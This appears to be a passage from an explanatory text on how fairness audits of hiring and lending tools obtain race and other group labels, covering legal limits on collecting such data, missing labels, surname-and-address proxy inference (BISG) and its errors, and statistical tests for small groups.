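In its 2024 *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, OMB calls its categories "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically. Calling race a social construct means that laws, institutions and everyday habits determine who counts as Black or white. The categories can still have serious consequences for the people in them. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), however, argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness researchers tend to treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like a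 date of birth.

Hanna and colleagues draw on sociological work that separates several things a racial label might measure. How people describe themselves can differ from the box they tick, from how strangers classify them, and from their ancestry or skin colour. For example, a Black Dominican applicant who identifies as Hispanic is counted only as Hispanic in an EEO-1 table, whatever race they also report, but an interviewer may see them as Black.

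The best way to measure group membership depends on how discrimination might occur. Employers' visual judgments, which the EEOC used to prefer, were closer than self-identification to what a prejudiced manager would have reacted to. Self-identification is more respectful and usually better for monitoring. A résumé scanner responds to neither, but it may respond to a name, a college or a postcode, and these can differ greatly among people who choose the same category.

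Hanna and colleagues also object that comparing individuals' labels can make racial inequality look like a property of the people labelled, when its causes may lie in structural marginalisation, such as segregated schooling that affects who has the qualifications a model rewards. This limits what an audit can explain, but an auditor still needs some form of label to establish that a disparity exists.

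Researchers often don't explain how they choose categories. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at the leading conference on algorithmic fairness. The papers used race inconsistently, sometimes within one analysis. Few described how their authors had chosen the categories, and even fewer justified the choice.

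The categories often resembled those in American law, but Abdu and colleagues found that the habits of computer science influenced the choice as much. Researchers value standard datasets and simple comparisons, and a dataset with only the labels "Black" and "white" makes both easy. If a paper does not explain its categories, a reader cannot tell whether a missing group was too small, had no labels or never occurred to the researchers.

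### Who may ask

Mortgage lenders covered by HMDA must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the lender must infer these from appearance or surname, using only the broad categories. It can therefore record a Vietnamese applicant who declines as "Asian" but not as "Vietnamese". Lenders do not have to guess for online, postal or telephone applications, so the labels can be blank when those applicants decline.

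For most consumer credit other than mortgages, by contrast, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, because a lender without this information cannot easily use it to discriminate. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rule, considered lifting the ban but decided in 2003 to keep it, partly for fear that the data would be misused. In *Fair Lending* (2008), the Government Accountability Office found that the lack of data made it harder for regulators and researchers to detect discrimination in non-mortgage loans.

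The ban on asking applicants their race made more sense when a loan officer read the application and decided. An online lender can store the answers where neither its staff nor its scoring model can access them. Regulation B lets a lender ask as part of a voluntary "self-test" of its own compliance, if it tells applicants that they need not answer and that the answer will not affect the decision. But a lender gains little by collecting data that could show it discriminated, so audits of credit cards and car loans usually depend on inferred labels. Age is an exception, since lenders normally know applicants' dates of birth.

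Employers have more freedom than lenders to ask about race and sex. But applicants can decline to answer, so an employer may comply with the Uniform Guidelines and still have large gaps in its data.

The law alone does not determine how companies handle demographic data. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked in or close to algorithmic fairness. Some had a legal duty to collect demographic data, while others had no access to any personal data. Many could not get the data they believed they needed to detect bias. Interviewees also raised questions that better access would not answer, such as how to define the groups, what counts as meaningful consent, and whether a private company should infer anybody's race.

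European law makes some groups much easier to measure than others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This prohibition does not cover sex or age. Explicit consent is one exception, but its validity is doubtful in recruitment because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. French law is stricter. In 2007, the Constitutional Council ruled against statistical studies that classify people by ethnic or racial origin.

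The AI Act created an exception for detecting and correcting bias. As first adopted, it allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not do. Developers had to restrict access to the data, keep it from being passed to others, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

The Digital Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it beyond those developers. This matters because the applicants' data is usually with the employer or bank that uses a tool, not the firm that built it. The European Commission had also proposed to require only that the processing be "necessary", but the Parliament and the member states both insisted on strict necessity. The exception lets an organisation use group labels, but applicants don't have to provide them.

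### The proposal to end the EEO-1

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC's Republican majority voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 and related reports. Private employers with at least 100 workers and some smaller federal contractors must file the EEO-1 every year. The report gives the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026).

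The EEOC first argues that the Constitution requires a government rule that makes employers classify people by race to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. It says that many of the employers that file in any given year face no relevant complaint of discrimination, and that it can request better-targeted data when it investigates a particular charge. Like the Justice Department, it fears that employers will discriminate to correct an imbalance in their figures.

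As evidence, the agency cites a case in which an appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that a hospital company had fired a white male executive because of his race or sex while it was trying to diversify its leadership. The case shows that the danger is real, but not that the annual report caused the dismissal or that the company would have acted differently without one.

Another argument in the proposal is that the categories are arbitrary, because they allow a comparison of Asian with white workers but not of Koreans with Indians, and because official definitions of "Hispanic" and "American Indian" have shifted for reasons unrelated to discrimination. Much of this is fair, but it supports improving the categories at least as much as abolishing them, since abolishing the report would reveal nothing about Koreans or Indians.

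The simplest argument for ending the EEO-1 filing requirement is cost. The EEOC estimates that it spends $3.9 million a year running the report, a significant sum for a small agency. About 110,000 private employers would no longer have to file, and the government expects savings across all the reports to reach at least $100 million in a given year.

Critics reply that the EEOC would lose a way to find discrimination that nobody has reported. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the agency has used the data to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the proposal, accused her colleagues of "kneecapping" the agency's "ability to protect workers". A group of former officials quoted in *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (Bricker, 2026) warned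 that employers would also lose industry figures that can alert them to problems in their own workplaces.

The proposal's weak point for algorithms is its reliance on individual charges. A person rejected by an automated tool generally cannot see how the tool treated anyone else, and so has little basis for a complaint. The EEO-1 would not fill that gap by itself, because it counts employees and has no data on rejected applicants.

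Ending the EEO-1 report would not remove labels from an employer's recruitment database, but it could weaken the standard that makes those labels comparable. New York City's audit rules use the EEO-1 categories, so the city might need to write its own list.

According to the law firm Seyfarth, the duty to file stands until the commission issues a final rule. The commission scheduled a public hearing for 11 August and took comments until 24 August. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

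The separate plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines matters more to auditors because the guidelines cover applicants. In the meantime, DirectEmployers (2026), an employer association, advises companies to keep collecting demographic data because of the guidelines and possible state requirements. California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting rules, although Massachusetts currently asks for a copy of the federal report.

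### When applicants do not answer

Missing labels are common in published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the 116 New York audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants. In several, the applicants without labels far outnumbered those with them. New York requires audits to include the number of people left out for this reason, but not how the tool treated them.

Leaving out applicants who did not state their group is harmless only if they resemble everyone else in the ways that affect the audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so B's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their group. If all of them belonged to B and the tool selected 10 of them, it would actually have selected 100 of 300 applicants in B. B's selection rate would then be 33.3% and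 its impact ratio 0.67.

Gerchick and colleagues put limits on how much such applicants could change a result. They assume that everyone without a label belongs to a single group, then consider the cases in which the tool selected none of them or all of them:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unlabelled)

highest possible rate = (selected + unlabelled) ÷ (applicants + unlabelled)

They divide both rates by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they hold constant. The table applies this method to group B, with A's rate fixed at 50%. The last two rows use a milder assumption they also tested, that unlabelled applicants are split between groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

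| Assumption about the 100 unlabelled applicants | B's selection rate | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 45% | 0.90 |
| All in B, 10 selected | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| All in B, none selected | 30% | 0.60 |
| All in B, all selected | 63.3% | 1.27 |
| 50 in B, none of them selected | 36% | 0.72 |
| 50 in B, all of them selected | 56% | 1.12 |

Across the New York audits that gave enough information, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unlabelled applicants had belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption, the figure was 28%. Neither percentage estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, and assuming that a tool rejected them all is just as extreme.

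The 28% result is more telling because it doesn't depend on the harshest assumption about who is missing. But an auditor using the milder assumption should explain why people who withhold their race would have the same racial make-up as those who disclose it, since people who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to answer.

The ratio can also fall outside these bounds, because people who do not belong to B must belong to another group and affect its rate. If the 90 rejected applicants in the example belonged to B and the 10 selected ones to A, the ratio would be 0.59, slightly below the bound of 0.60.

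An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's race. Employers know which applicants the tool selected even when they don't know those applicants' race, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish the selection rate of people without labels. In the example, knowing that the tool selected 10 of the 100 people without labels narrows B's possible selection rate from 30–63% to 31–48%.

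In the example, 47.5% of applicants with labels were selected, compared with 10% of those without. A gap that large suggests that the people without labels differ in some way from the rest. Perhaps they abandoned the application before reaching the questionnaire, in which case the gap may have little to do with race. An auditor should look for the reason before publishing a ratio of 0.9 that leaves out these 100 people.

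Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

### The case against being counted

People may have good reasons not to answer demographic questions. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) reject the assumption that more demographic data necessarily leads to fairer treatment. They distinguish risks to the individuals who disclose information from risks to whole communities, including people who disclosed nothing.

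The obvious danger for an individual is that a leaked file could reveal their sexual orientation, disability or religion to a manager or relative. Removing names does not always prevent this. If an office of 20 people reports one non-binary employee, colleagues may know who it is. The danger is greatest for the people audits most often miss, because members of small groups are easier to identify and some face worse consequences if they are identified.

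An organisation can also harm people by putting them in the wrong category. A form that accepts only "male" or "female" forces some applicants to misdescribe themselves or not answer. If the organisation uses those answers to adjust its model, the adjustment may benefit a group that these applicants do not belong to.

Accurate data can be used for purposes that nobody agreed to. In 2002 and 2003, the US Census Bureau gave border security officials tables showing how many people of Arab ancestry lived in particular cities and ZIP codes. The tables contained no names and drew on published data, but they could have helped an agency target neighbourhoods for surveillance. Advocates of a Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) category have to weigh the risk of such uses against the benefit of having the group appear in audits.

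Andrus and Villeneuve add that communities may lose control over what counts as unfair. If a company collects the data and chooses the measure, it can announce that a group's impact ratio is 0.9 and treat the matter as settled, even if members of the group think the tool should not score applicants' facial expressions at all.

Indigenous peoples have developed the fullest alternative. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a people has rights over data about itself, so the consent of individual members is not enough.

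The principles respond to cases such as that of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. In the early 1990s, university researchers took blood samples from members who understood that the research was about diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, which some members found deeply offensive. Arizona State University settled the tribe's claims in 2010.

A bias audit carries much less risk than a genetic study, and negotiating with hundreds of tribes about a few applicants each would be impractical for an employer. But a regulator or large vendor that pools records from many employers could agree with tribal representatives on the categories, the permitted uses and who sees the results first.

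### Collecting labels with less risk

The argument for collecting group labels is that even imperfect records can reveal a disparity. HMDA mortgage data showed that lenders were more than twice as likely to reject minority applicants as white ones, but the data omitted credit histories and other factors that might have explained the gap.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected details from lenders that the raw figures lacked. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) found that race still played an important part in lending decisions, though a much smaller one than the raw figures suggested. The researchers needed the original race labels to find the gap, and without the extra data they could have greatly overstated the role of race.

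Many of the dangers come from letting the same organisation hold the labels and make the decisions. Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World*, propose giving the sensitive data to a trusted third party. In hiring, the employer could give each applicant a random code, which the applicant would enter on the third party's website with their race, sex or disability. The employer would send the third party a list of codes and outcomes. The third party would match the two files, calculate the selection rates and return only the totals.

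This would reduce the chance that a manager sees an answer or that a developer feeds it into a model. Applicants would still have to trust the third party, because hackers could attack it and courts could order it to disclose its records. Clear deletion dates and a law barring other uses of the data would each limit both risks. Cryptography can further reduce the need for trust. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus et al., 2018) shows how to check a model for unfairness while people's sensitive attributes remain encrypted.

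Reporting only totals also helps, but the Census Bureau's tables on Arab ancestry show that totals protect individuals better than they protect groups. Totals can also expose individuals when the numbers are small, so publishers of statistics often suppress any cell with fewer than, say, ten people. In a bias audit, that rule would remove the small groups whose labels the third party had taken care to collect. The third party could instead combine several years or employers before publishing, or show the small counts only to a regulator bound by confidentiality.

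## Inferring group labels when nobody recorded them

Lenders generally may not ask credit card and car loan applicants about their race, so auditors have to estimate it. Estimating a person's group label from other data is called proxy inference. In the United States, auditors usually work from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the 2000s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described its version in a 2014 paper, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*.

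### How BISG works

BISG combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial breakdown of people with each common surname. The other gives the share of each racial group that lives in a particular small area. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines them:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means the auditor still has to rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. Suppose also that a Black American is four times as likely as anyone else to live in the applicant's neighbourhood.

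| Race | From the surname | Relative likelihood of the place | Product | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Black | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| Other | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but the address makes it more likely that they are Black.

Multiplying the two figures is correct only if surname and place are independent given race, meaning that among people of the same race, surname doesn't help predict where someone lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) argue in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption is often implausible, because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. If several branches of a white family live in a mostly Black neighbourhood, BISG will underestimate the chance that a resident with their surname is white.

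According to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, the Census Bureau's surname list covers only surnames that appear at least 100 times. For anyone with a rarer surname, the estimate depends almost entirely on the address.

### Whose race BISG gets wrong

Some Southern states ask voters to state their race when they register, so researchers can check BISG against people's own answers. Argyle and Barber did this for Florida and North Carolina in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2024). They used a version of BISG that also includes party registration, and labeled each voter with their most likely group. The table shows the share of each group that received the wrong label.

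| Self-reported group | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The overall error rate was only about 15%, because most voters in both states are white. But BISG missed almost everyone in the "Other" category, which covers people outside the four named groups, including Native American and multiracial voters. This is hard to avoid when each person is assigned to their most likely group, because a group that makes up 2% of the population will seldom be the most likely one for any particular person unless its members have distinctive surnames or live close together.

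Some researchers leave these groups out. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, which used BISG on claims in Washington State, reports no results for Native American or multiracial workers because the estimates for them are less reliable. That was reasonable, but it means inferring race didn't make either group visible.

Using the probabilities directly does not always solve the problem. In *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) examined a commercial voter file whose vendor estimates race in a similar way. In North Carolina, the vendor's labels undercounted Native American voters by 33% and Black voters by 28%. Adding up the underlying probabilities instead overcounted Native American voters by 64%.

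BISG misclassifies Black Americans mainly because many share surnames with white Americans, largely as a legacy of slavery. It therefore relies more on the address, and tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas. Argyle and Barber found an error rate of nearly 100% for Black voters in the wealthiest neighbourhoods, and about 50% where the median income was between $50,000 and $60,000. In a lending audit, many of the Black applicants with the best chance of approval would count as white.

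*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compared BISG labels with the race that small-business borrowers had reported when they took out pandemic relief loans. For every Black borrower BISG identified correctly, it made more than two errors, either missing a Black borrower or labelling someone else as Black.

Marriage causes another kind of error because many women take their husband's surname. A Chinese American woman who marries a man named Miller, for example, may be classified as white. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter files from six states and a version of BISG that adds first names. This method correctly identified 65% of Asian men but only 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women.

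Dasanaike tested this explanation with North Carolina records that show women's earlier surnames. Among Asian women who had changed their surname and now shared one with a partner of another race, inferring race from the current surname was correct for 13.5%, compared with 40.1% using the earlier surname. An audit that compares Asian women with Asian men could therefore find a difference that comes partly from errors in the labels.

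### How the errors change a measured disparity

An auditor can assign each applicant to their most likely group and then calculate approval rates. Some auditors do this only when the probability passes a threshold such as 80%, and leave everyone else out. Or the auditor can weight by probability, so that the applicant in the earlier example counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.32 of a white one. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, showed that both approaches can give the wrong figure for the disparity between groups.

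In one example, a lender receives 100 applications from a rich neighbourhood and 100 from a poor one. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the poor one, 30 belong to A and 70 to B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

An auditor who has only addresses, and assigns each person the most likely group for their address, will label everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The auditor will then measure a gap of 100 points between the groups. Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because this lender treats people in the same neighbourhood alike, whichever group they belong to.

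Now suppose the lender also favours group A within each neighbourhood. In the rich one, it approves 56 of the 70 A applicants and 18 of the 30 B applicants. In the poor one, it approves 12 of the 30 A applicants and 14 of the 70 B applicants.

| How the auditor assigns race | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| Likeliest group | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
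| Weighted by probability | 59.6% | 40.4% | 19.2 points |

Weighting misses almost half the gap because it assumes that A and B applicants from the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval. It therefore hides unequal treatment of neighbours, which auditors are often looking for.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million real mortgage applications, where they could check estimates based on location against recorded race. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

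Inferred labels can also understate a gap. Greenwald and colleagues studied applications to an online marketplace for small-business loans and used LinkedIn photographs to estimate how other people would perceive each applicant's race. The approval gap between Black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points by this measure but only 1.3 with BISG. The researchers suggest that lenders may be responding to regulators' use of BISG. A lender that approves more non-Black applicants from Black neighbourhoods can narrow the gap that regulators measure, even if it approves no more Black applicants. The results fit this explanation but do not prove that lenders do this deliberately.

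Xin and colleagues separated two effects of errors in inferred race, one that narrows the measured gap and one that widens it. They matched North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mislabeling some white voters as Black and some Black voters as white would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71. But both the errors and the premiums depended on where people lived, and the gap measured with inferred labels was $3.42. Location matters more in this data than it would in most audits, because the researchers had no individual prices. Even so, the result shows why an auditor cannot correct for BISG's errors with a standard adjustment.

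Chen and colleagues point out that weighting is accurate if the race estimate takes account of every input the algorithm used, because the algorithm gives two applicants with the same inputs the same decision whatever their race. This option exists for algorithms but not for human loan officers. An auditor would need another dataset that links all those inputs to race, which would be hard to find for car loans or credit cards.

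### What the data can establish

Without such a dataset or a strong assumption, the true disparity can remain unknown no matter how many applications the auditor has. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) argue that auditors should then report the full range of disparities that fit the data. Statisticians call this partial identification.

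In the example above, the auditor knows that 74 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood got loans and that 30 of the 100 belonged to B, but not how many of those 30 got loans. At least 4 of them must have, because only 70 applicants belonged to A, and all 30 could have. In the poor neighbourhood, anywhere from none to all of the 26 people who got loans could have belonged to B.

Altogether, the lender approved between 4 and 56 of the 100 B applicants. Since it made 100 loans, it approved between 44 and 96 of the A applicants. The gap in approval rates could be anywhere from 92 points in A's favour to 12 points in B's favour, so the data don't show which group did better.

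Better evidence about race narrows the range. If each neighbourhood were almost entirely segregated, with 95 applicants from one group and 5 from the other, the gap under the same approval figures would be between 38 and 58 points in A's favour. The auditor could then report a disparity without assuming anything about how the lender treated neighbours.

The ranges are least useful for small groups that live among everyone else. If, in every neighbourhood, a group made up 2% of applicants and the lender approved half of all applicants, the group's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The auditor could still use BISG to calculate a single figure, but it would depend mainly on the assumptions behind it.

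### The Ally case

The best-known use of BISG to enforce the law concerned Ally, one of the largest car lenders in the United States. Ally bought loans from car dealers and set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on risk, but let the dealer charge more and keep part of the difference. People made these decisions, but auditing them posed the same problem as auditing an algorithm, because nobody had recorded the borrowers' race.

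The CFPB and the Justice Department used BISG to estimate the race and ethnicity of Ally's auto-loan borrowers. They concluded that dealers had marked up interest rates by about 0.29 percentage points more for Black borrowers than for white ones, with smaller differences for Hispanic and Asian borrowers, a pattern no individual borrower could have seen. In December 2013 Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty, without admitting wrongdoing.

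Lenders objected that BISG exaggerated the disparities and that the agencies had ignored ordinary business reasons for different markups. Baines and Courchane (2014), in work for a lenders' association, tested BISG on mortgage data and found that it overstated racial gaps. CFPB officials also accepted in internal documents that the method might overestimate disparities, according to FI Showroom's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015).

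A disparity can be real and still be overestimated, and the overestimate matters when the size of the disparity determines how much a company pays. To compensate people under the settlement, the government also had to decide which individual borrowers belonged to the affected groups. Better averages would not have solved that problem, and a probability of 0.63 is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular borrower belongs to a group.

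The CFPB reached similar settlements with other car lenders until 2016. Congress overturned the bureau's guidance on car lending in 2018, although this did not prohibit BISG.

By 2026, federal credit regulators had largely given up the kind of case they used BISG for. In an internal memo of April 2025, the CFPB ruled out bias cases based solely on statistical evidence, and the 2026 change to Regulation B removed the effects test. It is unclear whether federal examiners still use the method for anything else. Lenders that still monitor their own non-mortgage loans need some way to estimate race.

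Some state insurance regulators have moved towards the use of inferred race. According to Xin and colleagues, a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter in New York both allow for insurers inferring race when they have no direct data.

### Characteristics that are harder to infer

BISG works as well as it does because surnames and neighbourhoods both differ by race and the Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of each. Neither condition holds for sexual orientation, since surnames reveal almost nothing about it and the ten-yearly census has no question on it. Government surveys do estimate how many disabled people live in each area, but surname and address are still poor guides to disability, because disabled people live almost everywhere and have the same surnames as everyone else.

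Lenders usually know an applicant's income, so they don't need to infer poverty. An employer could look up the poverty rate in an applicant's neighbourhood, but would have no second source comparable to a surname and would tend to miss poor people in wealthier areas.

Religion used to seem equally difficult to infer, but a new method makes it partly possible. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the census surname table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. These lists are unreliable on their own. "Lee" appeared on the list of Asian surnames, for example, but most people called Lee in the Florida voter file are white or Black. The method therefore checks groups of similar names against the places where those names are common.

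Suppose that 80% of one town and 20% of another belong to group X, and that everyone else belongs to group Y. In the first town, 10% of people have a certain type of surname, compared with 4% in the second. If each group has the same distribution of names in both towns, then 12% of X and 2% of Y must have that type of name. Repeating the calculation for other types of name gives the auditor a substitute for the missing census table.

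Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on religious sects in Lebanon, and on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census, with good results. The method could help auditors separate the groups that official forms combine as "Asian". But it requires names that differ between groups, so it would not work for sexual orientation or disability.

### When inference does harm

Inferring some characteristics may be morally wrong even where it is possible. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) use sexual orientation and gender identity as their main examples of traits that are often missing from data, unknown or impossible to measure. Inference can expose people who chose not to disclose these traits, and even an incorrect guess can harm someone if a hostile manager acts on it. Some people also have no settled orientation or gender identity for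 a classifier to predict.

In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, Bogen (2024) advises organisations to take great care before inferring characteristics that are hard to observe, and to distinguish what a person appears to be from what they are.

Inferred labels for a small group can also give false reassurance. If 500 of 10,000 job applicants are gay, a classifier that correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will flag 450 gay applicants and 950 others, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are not gay.

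If the hiring tool selects 30% of gay applicants and 50% of the rest, the true impact ratio is 0.6. But the tool selects 43.6% of the flagged applicants and 49.9% of the others, so the measured ratio is 0.87. The employer would have collected sensitive guesses about 10,000 people and concluded that a discriminatory tool satisfies the four-fifths rule.

### Measuring a group without labelling its members

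An audit needs to know how many members of a group the tool selected, which does not require knowing who they are. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) builds on this distinction, using a technique called quantification. The simplest version corrects the number of people flagged for the classifier's known error rates:

estimated share of the group = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

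In the example, the classifier flags 14% of all applicants. Subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate that 5% of applicants, or 500 people, are gay. The classifier flags 12.4% of the 4,900 people the tool selected, so by the same calculation about 150 of them are gay. The estimated selection rate for gay applicants is 150 out of 500, or 30%, which is correct.

The correction depends on the error rates being accurate and the same for selected and rejected applicants. If the auditor thought the false-alarm rate was 11%, the estimate would fall from 30% to 24%. Someone also has to train the classifier on people whose orientation is known and run it on every applicant, so the auditor must delete the individual results to protect applicants' privacy.

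Other approaches avoid guessing. Bogen suggests comparing places instead of people, such as approval rates in mostly Black and mostly white ZIP codes. This cannot show how a lender treats Black applicants who live in mostly white areas. Auditors can also search for clusters of applicants who get unusually poor results and then look for what they have in common. That could reveal a group nobody had thought to test, although many clusters will contain people with low credit scores or little experience.

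An auditor may also be able to use labels that another organisation already holds. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, lets two organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their records. A lender and a benefits agency could use it to find the loan approval rate for people who receive disability benefits, without the lender learning who receives them or the agency learning who applied for a loan. Disabled people who claim no benefits would still be missing from the result.

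## Testing groups that are too small for the usual statistics

Even with an accurate label for every applicant, an auditor may be unable to tell how a tool treats a small group. If the tool rejects 10 of a group's 15 applicants, it may disfavour the group, or the result may be bad luck. Auditors normally use a significance test to distinguish the two, which works well for large groups but has little chance of detecting most disparities in small ones.

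### Statistical significance

A tool that gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, whatever their group, will select 15 people on average from a group of 30, but any number from 10 to 20 would be unremarkable. A significance test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if two groups had the same chance of selection. That probability is called the p-value, and auditors conventionally call a gap significant if the p-value is below 5%.

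The usual test for selection rates is the two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to the pymetrics data:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator, called the standard error, is the typical size of a gap that chance produces. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 5%.

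In the running example, the tool selected 3,000 of 6,000 applicants in group A and 54 of 150 in group C. The gap is 14 percentage points and the standard error is about 4.1 points, so z is about 3.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

Statistical significance depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the disparity. Group B's selection rate is only 4 points below A's, but its z is about 3.9, higher than C's, because B has 3,850 members. An auditor needs the impact ratio to measure the gap and the significance test to judge how easily chance could explain it.

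### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. Suppose a tool selects 50% of a large reference group and has a true selection rate of 40% for a group of 30. It will select 12 of the 30 on average, but the z-test finds a significant gap only if it selects nine or fewer, which happens about one time in five. The group would need about 190 members for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a common target in research.

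The table compares the z-test with the four-fifths rule, which takes no account of group size. The reference group's rate is 50% throughout.

| Members of the group | Chance that a fair tool gives a ratio below 0.8 | Chance that the z-test detects a true rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 9% |
| 30 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 54% |
| 190 | Under 1% | 79% |

A non-significant result for a group of 30 is weak evidence that the tool is fair. Larger disparities are easier to detect. If the group's true rate were 25%, half the reference group's rate, a test with 30 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

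A test's power also depends on how selective the tool is. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the smallest groups in which a disadvantage could be statistically significant. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, a disadvantage in a group of 10 is significant only if the tool rejects at least nine members. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the smallest group that can show a significant disadvantage has 35 members, all of them rejected, so a test would not flag a tool that rejected everyone in a group of 20.

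Low statistical power favours the employer when a complainant relies on statistics. A digest of rulings by the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development includes *Moncrief v. Gardner Baking*, a 1992 case in which a worker tried to prove disparate impact from two promotion rounds. The claim failed because the numbers were too small to support a confident conclusion.

### New York's 2% rule

New York City's rules for Local Law 144 let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection added this exception after public comments on its second draft of the rules, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*.

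When an auditor omits a category's ratio, the Rules of the City of New York still require the published summary to give the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. A reader can therefore calculate the missing ratio. For example, if an auditor left out group C but disclosed its 36% selection rate, a reader could divide that by group A's 50% to get 0.72.

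The 2020 census suggests which groups in New York City fall below the threshold. The percentages come from *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024), and each row covers only non-Hispanic people.

| Group | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
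| Two or more races | 1.83% | 1.57% | 3.40% |
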